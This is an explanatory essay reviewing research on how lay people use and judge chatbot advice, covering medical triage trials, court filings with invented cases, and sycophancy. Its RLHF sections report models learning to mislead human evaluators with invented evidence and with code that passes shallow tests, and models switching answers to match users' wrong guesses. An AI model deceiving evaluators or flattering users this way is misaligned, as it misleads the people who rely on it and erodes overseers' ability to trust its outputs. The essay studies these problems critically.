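Participants had to separate the relevant conditions the LLM suggested from the wrong ones. The LLM mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant. Picking at random from the LLM's suggestions would have scored 34.0%, so the participants' own judgment added less than five percentage points.

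Some chatbot users may not have bothered to write down everything they had considered, but the control group answered the same question and did better. Search engine users tend to read about one disease at a time, often on an NHS page, and that may make it easier to see which disease fits.

Doctors have trouble with this step too. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the model scored well below the model alone, although the tasks in the two trials differed too much to compare the sizes of the gaps. Bean and colleagues tested mostly people with no medical training and had no group of doctors, so their trial doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same chatbot.

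One participant seems to have deliberately withheld some information and then used it to test the conditions the model suggested. This kind of check requires no medical knowledge. Two others appeared to judge the model as they would a person, and one gave the reason that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The usual ways of testing medical AI did not predict these results. The models mostly passed a set of medical exam questions on the same ten conditions. In another test, GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use lay language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each vignette were unrelated to real people's scores.

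### A symptom checker that helped

An earlier German trial found no benefit from an LLM even though participants did not have to describe symptoms themselves. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people without professional medical training one of 27 vignettes that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app, and chose again.

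Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after they saw Ada's results, but barely changed after they saw ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. The participants did not talk to either system. The researchers had entered the symptoms in advance and showed only the results, so participants could not have left out an important fact. The lack of improvement with ChatGPT must therefore have come from its advice or from how people interpreted it.

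Nearly all of the difference between Ada and ChatGPT came from cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. Lay people are cautious about these cases, and at first the Ada group recognized only 13.1% of them and the ChatGPT group 16.3%. Ada raised its group's figure to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered its group's to 8.1%. ChatGPT seemed to help in emergencies, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but these percentages correspond to about 22 people, and a change of five people could be chance. ChatGPT therefore mainly led people to see doctors unnecessarily, which wastes time and money but is much less dangerous than leaving a brain hemorrhage untreated.

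Kopka and colleagues also counted how often people followed good and bad advice, which would show whether they could tell the two apart, but the counts are inconsistent. According to the paper, 38 ChatGPT users switched to a right answer after good advice and 14 abandoned a right answer after bad advice, a total of 52, yet only 50 people in that group changed their answer at all. Estimating *G* and *L* from these figures would therefore be unwise.

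The researchers' interviews with another 24 people suggest why the app did better. Ada gave likelihoods, such as how many out of 100 people with these symptoms have a particular condition, and interviewees found them useful. ChatGPT gave no such numbers. Some people who saw a list of very different and sometimes serious possibilities decided to see a doctor quickly because they couldn't weigh one against another. One said they were "so confused" because ChatGPT had listed the worst diagnoses first. A doctor reading the same list would know which conditions were rare.

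The researchers picked Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, so it is not a typical symptom app. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how often symptom apps, LLMs and lay people chose the right level of care. Apps were right 11.5% to 90.0% of the time, LLMs 57.8% to 76.0%, and lay people 47.3% to 62.4%. Someone who downloads an app at random could easily do worse than someone who asks an LLM.

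### Newer models

The models in both trials are old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the Oxford trial, and that its replacements were much less likely to make errors in potentially urgent situations. It also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If so, ChatGPT would now be more likely to ask how the headache began when a participant forgot to say it was sudden.

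A large Chinese trial used somewhat newer models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes 6,360 participants who each read one of 48 vignettes, named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either DeepSeek (version v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. The trial ran from April to July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published by early December 2026.

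Those results would be valuable because each person answered before and after using the tool, so the researchers could measure gains and losses separately. They also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced physicians. According to the registry, the physicians worked without DeepSeek, so the trial could show whether a lay person with an LLM does as well as a doctor, but not whether a doctor handles the LLM's errors better. The exclusion rules may favor DeepSeek, because the researchers excluded people in the LLM group who finished in under six minutes but excluded people in the search group only if they finished in under three, which removes more of the hasty users from the LLM group.

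No published trial seems to have measured how well members of the public decide what to do about their symptoms with help from a model released in 2026. The closest large study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms talked to a Gemini-based chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, using either the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history or questions the model chose.

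The researchers counted the chatbot as right if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a doctor or other provider. By this measure, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The version that asked standard questions was right 77.5% of the time and the version that asked its own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When doctors read the same transcripts and wrote their own lists, they were right less often than the chatbot.

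So a chatbot can recover much of what lay people leave out if it asks for it. It is still unclear what people do after reading the chatbot's list, because Breda and colleagues scored only the list. A list of five possibilities gives a lay reader even more to sort through than the two or so that the Oxford participants saw. The study also had no group without AI, and its user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model.

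Ordinary chatbots still don't reliably interview people before advising them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that opened with a vague and harmless-sounding message. One began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply.

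The models did ask more questions than GPT-4o had asked the person with the headache. Eight of the 12 first replies contained at least three questions relevant to urgency, usually alongside the advice. A tired patient could still read the part about bland food and close the chat. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 combinations, although only one model then asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The study used four invented cases with one run each and involved no patients. But the results suggest that chatbots are weakest when the user's description makes the problem sound minor, and a lay person is more likely than a doctor to describe a serious problem that way.

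### Acting patients

The participants in the Oxford and German trials were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI research group at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts and is unlikely to forget to mention it. Real patients also have more reason to read the answer carefully than a participant who was paid £2.25 for the whole task.

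In other ways, the actors had an advantage over real patients. They weren't in pain or frightened, and they had a written account of the case that included every important symptom, whereas a real patient may never have noticed that one leg is swollen. The control group was acting too, so acting alone does not explain why people with a search engine named more relevant conditions than people with an LLM. Acting probably makes the 34.5% a poor estimate of how often real patients find the right condition but has little effect on the difference between the groups.

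### The dispute over triage tests

Other tests involve no human users and grade the chatbot's own triage, its judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. Within weeks, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) had tested it on 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of its responses to emergency cases, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

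Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues published a more detailed reply in March 2026 and later revised it heavily. In the revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), they point out that the 52% comes from 64 responses to just four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 failures. The test was also set up like an exam, with four lettered options and a ban on clarifying questions.

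In their first experiments, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and varied only the form of the answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer with a letter, it chose the one for emergency care in none of 25 trials, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four trials when answering with a letter and in all 25 when using its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. From results like these, the first version of the reply concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

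The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the pattern reversed. On the four emergency vignettes, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses with the original exam-style prompt. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient wording but had the models answer with a single letter, it was 21%. They withdrew their claim about natural conversation and now argue only that the format strongly affects the score.

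All of the free answers that counted as failures told the patient to get medical care soon, and many were conditional. For one of the ketoacidosis vignettes, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not measure them. The scorers recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers, including some of these, rated 20 safe.

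This is a fair defense of the models, and the 52% can't be taken as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself, but it had failed only one of the same four vignettes in their basic form. But conditional advice leaves the last step of triage to the patient. A doctor knows what ketones are and how long it is safe to wait for a reading. A frightened person without a meter has to read as far as the condition in the advice, understand it and act on it, and the Oxford participants often failed to pick the right item from a much shorter list. Neither side of the dispute tested whether patients act on such advice correctly.

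Friends and relatives can also affect the answer. Hua and colleagues cite another result from the ChatGPT Health study, in which some messages mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the product much more likely to change its recommendation (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), usually toward less urgent care. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect. A lay person whose spouse has just said it's nothing could easily repeat that to the chatbot and receive the same opinion back as medical advice.

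The format problem barely affects the main results of the Oxford trial, because participants wrote to the chatbots however they liked and chose among the five levels of care themselves. But the models' own 56.3% average on level of care came from a forced choice, so it could be too low or too high.

### A case of bromide poisoning

These studies all measure decisions rather than injuries. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by the patient's doctors, describes an injury to a 60-year-old man. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, but found only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

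A man came to an emergency department believing that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. Doctors suspected bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week stay and was still well two weeks later.

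The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answers included bromide. It noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

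ChatGPT may therefore have given him a chemically correct answer that was disastrous when applied to his diet. A chemist or a dietitian would have seen at once that the answer did not apply to food. The man knew enough about nutrition to devise the experiment but not enough to see the danger, and nobody else seems to have stopped him for three months. It is impossible to tell how much the chatbot is to blame, since giving up chloride was his own idea and he might have found bromide some other way.

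OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. ChatGPT's mistake in this case may now be rarer. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake.

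### How often people come to harm

Nobody knows how common such injuries are. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If one in a million of them came to serious harm as a result, that would be 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year. None of the trials described here could detect a rate that low, and a single case report is consistent with either that many injuries or only a handful.

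Case reports are a poor way to find out how often chatbots harm people, because doctors write up unusual cases. Bromism is rare enough that the hospital looked for a cause, and the patient eventually explained what he had done. A more ordinary harm would be a heart attack or a late cancer diagnosis in someone a chatbot had reassured, and it would look like any other case unless somebody asked about the chatbot. The benefits are just as hard to count. Bean and colleagues note that stories of patients who diagnosed themselves correctly with an LLM are now common, but nobody has counted those patients or the people a chatbot has sent to the hospital in time.

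## Telling a wrong answer from a right one without expertise

Many participants in the Oxford trial didn't pick a relevant condition even though a chatbot had named one. They could not have made the diagnosis themselves, so they had to judge the chatbot's. How well people can judge an answer depends largely on how much time and knowledge it takes to check, and some answers take far more than others.

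### Questions that skilled outsiders could not answer

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) wanted questions whose answers are very hard to check. Their question set, *GPQA*, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had a PhD in the subject or were working toward one. Other specialists in the same field and outsiders with similar training in a different field tried to answer them. The outsiders could use any website except an AI assistant, and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%.

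Guessing among four options gets about 25% of the questions right. If people guessed whenever they could not work out the answer, the outsiders worked out only about 12% of the questions and the specialists about 53%. The outsiders only had to pick the right answer from the four options, not produce it themselves. If a physicist with half an hour and a search engine usually can't tell the right chemistry answer from three wrong ones, a chatbot user with two minutes has little chance of telling whether an answer is right.

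Part of the gap between specialists and outsiders on GPQA is by design, because the question writers earned a bonus when specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not. As a result, the questions are hard to look up, while most questions that people bring to chatbots are easier to check. GPQA is good evidence that some answers are almost impossible for an outsider to verify, but it doesn't show how common such answers are.

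The best models now score higher on these questions than the specialists did. An outsider who copies a model that is right 90% of the time will do far better than the 34% he could expect from his own research, but he can't tell which 10% of the answers are wrong.

### How lay people rate medical answers

People who can't check an answer still have to decide whether to believe it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in *NEJM AI*) reports three experiments in which 300 people judged medical answers. The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer each one. Four physicians graded the AI's replies for accuracy, and the researchers then picked 30 accurate AI replies, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 replies by doctors.

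In one of the experiments, 96 people each rated ten of these replies without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' replies | Accurate AI replies | Inaccurate AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the reply (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI replies about as much as the doctors' replies. They rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI replies as invalid and 5% of the accurate ones, which suggests they had only a weak sense of which replies were accurate. In another experiment, 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

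The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds, because the HealthTap doctors' replies were often hurried and badly typed, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's. It is reasonable for a patient to prefer a clear reply to a garbled one, although clarity is a poor guide to accuracy.

The "inaccurate" label is also loose. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a reply was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in the inaccurate group. The physicians seem to have known that an AI had written the replies, which probably affected their ratings. When three of them graded the doctors' replies too, they rated the AI's as significantly less accurate, but six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the supposedly inaccurate replies may therefore have been acceptable,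 in which case the lay readers were right to trust them.

In a smaller study of much newer models, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 replies without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT scoring best on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the lay people liked all three about equally. The ChatGPT replies that the physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for the lay people to understand.

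These results fit the idea that lay people judge how an answer reads while doctors judge its content, but they can't establish it. The researchers asked physicians to rate accuracy and harm, but asked lay people to rate trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three models could easily differ in accuracy and be equally easy to read. The lay people also had little to catch, since the physicians flagged almost no invented facts. The researchers had capped Claude's replies at 300 tokens, roughly 225 words, which may have lowered its scores for completeness. Ten lay people are also too few to represent patients in general, and the average age of this group was about 25, with half studying for a bachelor's degree.

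### An answer in place of "I don't know"

In most experiments on AI advice, participants have to answer. Outside the laboratory, someone who can't judge an answer can admit it and ask somebody else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit it when an AI is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

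The researchers chose these details because few people write about them online, so a model trained on text would probably make something up. They also chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got such questions wrong almost every time. After the first experiment, they stopped querying the model live and showed participants wrong answers it had given earlier.

In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. In the one experiment where people rated their confidence, the average was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

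People lost 18.3 of 27.5 points of accuracy, so bad advice displaced about two-thirds of the answers they would have got right. If they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have kept all of those answers. In the dermatology study, the share of right answers displaced was about 30% for lay people with LLM explanations. Those participants could look at a photograph and had already committed to an answer, whereas most people have only a vague memory of what color a football team wore in a film.

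Financial stakes helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked the AI less often and were right more often than people who used the AI with no money at stake. But in the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with AI still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. Under the payment rule, an average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while declining every question would have lost nothing.

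The AI's advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. When no money was at stake and the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

The experiments measure how bad advice affects people, but not how often AI gives bad advice. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, got most of the same film questions right, though all the ones the researchers tried got the hardest question wrong. Participants also had little reason to suspect that someone had picked the questions to make the AI fail. In ordinary life, a person who gets an answer from a good model should usually become more confident and stop saying "I don't know". People probably do decline to answer less often when the advice is usually right, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

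The AI was wrong on nearly every question, yet participants became much more confident, which shows how little they could tell from the answers themselves. The experiments had no group of film experts, so they can't show whether knowing the subject would have helped.

### Training on human approval

Developers can unintentionally make wrong answers harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training LLMs, people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the LLM until its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this procedure rewards the LLM for producing them.

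Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each group judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF.

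Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The important figure is how often evaluators accepted an output that was wrong:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
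| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's outputs had changed. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

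The programming results are more worrying in one respect, because the students did check the programs by running them. But in a pilot study, people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, and the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote programs that were hard to read but often passed all of the students' tests. In one case, its program looked correct to the evaluator because it passed all of their tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

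Time limits explain some of this. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people around fifteen minutes to read. Nobody could check an argument against the whole passage in three minutes. The researchers did not compare evaluators of different skill, so we can't tell from the study whether experts would have resisted better. It does suggest that people who could have found the error with enough time will miss it when they are rushed, as patients and students often are.

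The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct, and the wrong answers from these models misled evaluators much less often. That is encouraging for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It helps less with a question about jaw pain, because a developer can't automatically check what would have happened to the patient.

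### Court cases that do not exist

If people missed errors only because checking takes effort, they would rarely be fooled by something they could check in a minute. Invented court citations are a good test of this. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and LLMs sometimes make up decisions, complete with names and dates. Anyone can look up a case to see whether it exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so from the nonprofit Free Law Project.

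In 2023 a New York judge penalized two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the database held 2,203 matters in October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, had counted 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. The total has since grown more than fivefold, but the proportions have hardly changed.

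The counts don't show that self-represented people are about one and a half times as likely as lawyers to cite an invented case, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. Suppose self-represented people filed 60% of the documents found to cite invented cases and lawyers filed 40%. If self-represented people filed 30% of all AI-assisted documents, an invented case was about 3.5 times as likely in one of theirs as in a lawyer's. If they filed 75%, it was half as likely.

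There are only hints about what share of AI-assisted court documents people without lawyers file. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes Stanford research on civil suits in two California counties. More than a third of the suits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. The headline suggests that people without lawyers may be filing a large part of the AI-assisted documents. If so, their error rate would look better than the raw counts do.

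The database also includes only fabrications that a court noticed and discussed. Only some judges and opponents check every citation. Courts may also be more likely to write about certain litigants. Charlotin said in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that many of the self-represented people whom courts have penalized are "also vexatious litigants", people who repeatedly bring cases without good grounds. Their invented citations were often one of several reasons for the penalty.

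Self-represented people are still likely to be worse at catching these errors. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), courts have observed that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that an AI can invent a case. The free tools largely solve the access problem, but only for someone who already suspects that a citation might be fake. A person who has never heard of invented cases sees a case name, a court and a year, and has little reason to look the case up.

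Lack of legal knowledge can't explain the 587 entries involving lawyers, who have the databases and a professional duty to check. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Lawyers at firms that small often have no colleague to review a brief and little time to do it alone. Many of the lawyers also hadn't understood that AI tools can be wrong. Buying a specialist product does not remove the risk. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations (invented content that a model presents as fact), hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

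Legal training matters more for errors that a quick search won't reveal. A cited case may be real but not support the argument, or a later court may have overturned it. Finding this out means reading and understanding the decision, which takes a lawyer a while and may be beyond a tenant fighting an eviction. The database includes such errors, but courts also find them harder to spot, so it probably undercounts them more than it does invented cases. A self-represented person who carefully looks up every citation could therefore still file a worthless argument that cites only real cases.

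### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Experts also skip easy checks when they are busy with difficult ones. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to judge an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. Each participant wrote 12 questions about three of their papers.

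Without prompting, all ten scientists found substantive errors where the system had misread a paper. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system replied that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist pointed out that it works by diffraction, as the name suggests. The system's answer is fluent and on topic, and most readers outside the field would accept it.

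But only one of the ten scientists deliberately checked the citations, though the system often got authors, journals and page numbers wrong. Another noticed a mistake only because it was in their own name. When the researchers gave the scientists a checklist of 34 questions about specific kinds of error, more of them found invented citation details. The paper's table lists eight who did, but its text names only five. The scientists also found the checklist tiring, so few people would use it every day.

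The study was small, and the system ran on Mixtral, an older open model that makes more of these mistakes than current ones do. The scientists may also have ignored the references because they already knew their own papers, and they would perhaps be more careful with a stranger's. Still, their expertise seems to have drawn their attention to the science and away from details like the references, which non-specialists could check about as well if someone told them to.

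Teaching people where AI models tend to fail has produced mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers taught people the kinds of exam question that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. The lessons did not make people more accurate at answering questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone can correctly see that the model will fail and still be unable to solve the problem. When they instead measured how well people predicted the model's failures, teaching did help. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong does little to help someone in an exam who can't find the right one, but the man with the sore jaw needs only enough doubt to call a doctor.

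## Agreeable answers and what they do to beginners

The man with the sore jaw had little reason to doubt the chatbot, because it had agreed with him. Chatbots agree with users' mistaken beliefs partly because of how they are trained. Beginners probably get more of this agreement than experts do, since they have more mistaken beliefs.

### How training rewards agreement

RLHF, the training on human ratings that made wrong answers harder to catch in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, can also make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their account, a base model gives each possible answer with some probability. Training then makes answers with a high reward (a high predicted rating) more likely:

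new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief. For simplicity, assume that all answers agreeing with it earn one reward and all answers correcting it earn another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a fixed factor. If agreement earns more and the factor is 3, a base model that agreed 20% of the time goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, which means it agrees 43% of the time after training. If corrections earn more by the same margin, the odds fall to 1 to 12 and the trained model agrees 8% of the time. The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of answer earns the higher reward.

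The damage from training also depends on how likely the base model was to agree with the false belief. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the factor of 3 raises that to just 2.9%. Training does the most damage on questions where the base model was about as likely to agree as to disagree.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether agreeing with users or correcting them scores better in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

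The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored better and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. Commercial developers' reward models may behave differently.

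Reward models learn from people's choices, so the preference for agreement presumably starts with the raters. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. A rater may like a supportive tone, and one who shares the user's false belief will also mistake the correction for an error.

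Shapira and colleagues suspect that this second problem is worst when the person asking the question also rates the answer. If so, beginners would supply many of the misleading ratings, because they often ask questions based on a false premise without knowing it. The researchers have not tested the idea, but one incident fits it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs*, OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

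### What a wrong guess costs a student

The chance that a model misleads a user by agreeing is the chance that the user states a false belief multiplied by the chance that the model then agrees with it. Beginners are more likely to state false beliefs, almost by definition. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured how readily five OpenAI models agree with such statements.

He gave each model 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question appeared once on its own and four more times with a student's guess in front of it. In two versions the student asked about a single answer ("Is it…?"), which was right in one version and wrong in the other. In the other two the student wavered between two answers, which included the right one in only one version. The models had to reply with only a letter.

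GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, got 68% of the questions right when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy rose by as much as 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by as much as 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one, a gap of about 30 points. For GPT-4o, which started at 84%, the gap was about 8 points. The table shows how often a right or wrong guess changed a model's answer.

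| Model | Switched to an answer the student mentioned | Switched to some other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

The larger models were harder to sway, but the newer and generally more capable GPT-4.1 was swayed more than GPT-4o. The small models matter because OpenAI sometimes used them for people without a subscription, including many students.

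For GPT-4.1 nano, Arvin also recorded the probability of each letter. On one question the right answer was B. These are the probabilities with and without a wrong guess from the student:

| Answer | No guess | Student mentions C | Student mentions A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B (right) | 63.7% | 1% | 0% |
| C | 20.7% | 98.9% | 0% |
| D | 14.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

The model gives three different answers to the same question, depending on what the student says first. But it retains some of its knowledge. When the student wavers between A and D, the model picks D, which it had treated as possible, over A, which it had ruled out.

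A student's guess is some evidence about the answer, so an unsure model might reasonably give it some weight. But here the guess raised the odds of C against B from about 1:3 to about 99:1, a factor of roughly 300. That shift would be justified only if students asked about C about 300 times as often when C is right as when B is right, and no real student is that reliable.

Arvin worries that such models will speed up learning for knowledgeable students and reinforce the misunderstandings of the rest. His results support the worry about reinforcement better than the claim about faster learning. Suppose two students take a 100-question test and tell GPT-4.1 nano their guess each time. One is wrong on 60 questions and the other on 20. If each wrong guess makes the model 15 percentage points less likely to give the right answer, the weaker student misses about nine corrections and the stronger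 student about three. The model is more accurate after a right guess, but students who guessed right already had the answer, so the extra accuracy may reassure them without teaching them anything new.

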